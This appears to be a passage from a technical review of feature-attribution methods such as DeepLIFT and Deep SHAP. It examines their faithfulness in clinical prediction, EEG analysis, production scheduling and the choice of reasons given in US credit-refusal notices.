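The check can also raise false alarms. In the tangermeme tutorial, Captum reported gaps of about 2.3 to 3.8 for correct scores because it measured the gap after applying a user-supplied correction for DNA. Rounding also produced larger gaps on a GPU than on a CPU, though still below 0.0001. The tutorial suggests that a missing rule usually produces gaps above 0.01, but a sensible threshold depends on the scale of the output.

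False alarms may tempt people to turn off SHAP's check that scores add up to the model's output. An April 2024 report on SHAP's *Issues* page describes DeepExplainer scores that did not add up to a TensorFlow model's output. Developers of software that uses shap got past a related error by disabling the check in some of their tests, though they noted on GitHub that the scores might then be inaccurate. SHAP's maintainers loosened an overly tight tolerance in March 2025, which should give people less reason to disable the check.

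### Clinical prediction

Medical researchers often judge importance scores by whether they fit clinical knowledge. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez did so for ISeeU, their network for predicting death in intensive care. Across their validation patients, coma-scale readings tended to be scored as most important, followed by age. Doctors already know that both matter and could have given this ranking without seeing the network. One could test whether the scores reflect how the network makes its predictions by replacing a patient's coma-scale readings with the reference values and comparing the change in predicted risk with the scores, but the paper reports no such test.

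ISeeU's hourly scores look plausible, which makes them easy to overinterpret. The network takes 22 measurements for each of the first 48 hours, and it receives fixed facts, such as whether the patient arrived after surgery, as 48 identical values. DeepLIFT gave these identical values different scores, sometimes with opposite signs. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez treat the differences as evidence that the network had learned interactions between measurements.

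A simpler explanation may be that the network puts different weights on copies of the same fact, here whether the patient arrived after surgery, which is repeated at each hour. A network with weights of 3 and −1 on two copies makes the same predictions for real patients as one with weights of 1 and 1, because only the sum of the weights matters. But the first network's scores make surgery appear to raise the risk at one hour and lower it at the next. No patient can arrive after surgery at one hour and not at the next, so the separate scores have no medical meaning. The total over all 48 hours, which the paper also plots, is easier to defend.

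Many hourly laboratory values were missing, including about 98% for bilirubin and 93% for bicarbonate, and the researchers filled most gaps from neighbouring hours. A high score at a particular hour may therefore be for a test result copied from another hour. If a patient had no bilirubin test, the network received the average value, which was also the reference, so bilirubin scored zero.

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) used Captum's version of Deep SHAP to find which EEG channels mattered to a network that detects depression. It explained 4,000 test samples, using 40 random training samples as the background set in each round of cross-validation. The researchers warn that the results may be sensitive to the choice of background set. Their concern is reasonable, since Yuan and colleagues found noticeable variation even with 100 background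 samples in their study of intensive-care records.

The EEG researchers ranked channels by average absolute score, which discards the direction of each effect. A channel whose scores alternate between +1 and −1 would rank above one with a steady score of 0.8, even though the alternating scores cancel out. This ranking works for finding channels that affect the output at some moment, but it doesn't show which ones push the prediction toward depression.

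### Agreement between methods and human judgement

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) gave people DeepLIFT explanations in a user study on detecting arousals, brief disturbances of sleep. To support the choice of DeepLIFT, the researchers compared it with GradientSHAP, which averages gradients between the input and random references. The two methods' overall rankings of the recording channels correlated at 0.93.

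The two methods disagreed widely about one channel, which this figure does not show. DeepLIFT ranked the pulse second in importance across the dataset, but the pulse was the channel where the two methods agreed least on which moments mattered. A clinician looking at one night's recording would see the scores for individual moments, so the overall ranking is weak support for using the scores this way.

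Tests on people measure whether explanations help someone do a task, which is separate from whether they accurately represent how the network works. A clinician may do well by ignoring a bad explanation, just as the 54 testers in the study of defective networks relied mainly on wrong predictions and seldom on the attribution maps. A convincing explanation may also help when the network's prediction is right and do harm when the prediction is wrong.

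In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024) tried to make the comparison with expert knowledge more demanding. They used Deep SHAP to explain a network that schedules factory jobs. They complained that explanation methods often cannot be proved wrong, so they wrote down hypotheses in plain language and checked the scores against them. They based these hypotheses on knowledge of the factory, statistics of the data and the reward that the network had learned to maximise.

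Stating expectations before looking at the scores makes it harder to invent an explanation for whatever they show. The reward is also a better basis for those expectations than general expertise, because it shaped this particular network. But it describes what the network should have learned, which may not be what it did learn. If the reward penalises late jobs and deadlines receive no attribution, the network may have found another way to avoid delays, or the scores may be wrong. Changing the deadlines and rerunning the network would help distinguish these explanations.

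### Choosing the reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. The official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that relies on an unfaithful explanation could therefore break the law as well as mislead the applicant.

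*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines a procedure for choosing these reasons that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later applied to patent. The procedure groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to split the difference in the log-odds of default among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares. The procedure does not use DeepLIFT, so its problems concern the Shapley value itself.

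Before evaluating the procedure, the paper examines why tests of faithfulness disagree. The sufficiency test keeps only the features identified in an explanation and checks whether the prediction holds. The comprehensiveness test removes those features and checks whether the prediction falls. The earlier function 3 × max(a, b) + c shows how the two tests can conflict. With all three inputs at 1 and a reference of zero, the output is 4.

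| Explanation | Output with only this feature | Fall in output without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| "a" | 3 | 0 |
| "c" | 1 | 1 |

Sufficiency ranks a higher because a alone preserves most of the output. Comprehensiveness ranks c higher because b can replace a. The rankings differ without any measurement error because sufficiency measures what is enough to produce the output, while comprehensiveness measures what the output depends on.

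The paper rewrites eight published tests in a common form to locate such differences. For each test, the form specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the output would support the explanation, and how to combine the results. The paper concludes that the tests share a general idea of faithfulness, meaning accuracy about the model's behaviour, but specify different relations between an explanation and that behaviour. A list of scores does not show which relation it is meant to describe, so that choice has to come from the explanation's purpose. This argument is persuasive for tests that alter inputs, but the paper leaves out tests that retrain or alter the model and does not try to settle whether an explanation should also match the model's internal steps.

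The purpose of a refusal notice helps determine which reference profile to use. Suppose each percentage point of available credit that an applicant uses adds 0.05 to the log-odds of default, and each year of credit history subtracts 0.2. An applicant uses 60% of their credit and has three years of history. Compared with a strong profile of 10% and ten years, credit use adds 2.5 to the log-odds and short history adds 1.4. Compared with a barely approved profile of 50% and eight years, credit use adds 0.5 and short history adds 1. The main reason for refusal changes from credit use to short history, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

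Wells Fargo's illustration uses a strong profile, set at the favourable 75th percentile of each feature. The paper argues for a profile near the approval threshold, because the notice should show applicants where they fell short. One example in the official interpretation supports this by using applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Another uses the average of all applicants, so the law doesn't require a profile near the threshold.

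Interactions are harder to settle. In the paper's example, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The last column below extends the example with the scores Deep SHAP would give if a network computed the joint effect as 4 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4), where x₁ is 3.9 for the short history and x₂ is 1.1 for the high credit use. Both are zero in the reference.

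| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor changes | Deep SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 3.12 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the lender used exact Shapley values, a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would help the applicant more. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

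Ranking factors by their individual effects would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would count as having an effect. The paper therefore proposes no replacement rule, but asks lenders who use Shapley values to justify why a factor's share of the difference should determine whether an applicant is told about it. The example is hypothetical, and the paper does not measure how often real notices would change.

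Deep SHAP would produce a third notice, naming credit history and missed payments. Credit history is one of the two most useful factors to correct, but the notice would include it only because the Rescale rule gives the larger input more of the joint effect. If x₁ and x₂ swapped values, the notice would name credit use instead of credit history, even though the exact Shapley values and the effect of correcting each factor would stay the same.
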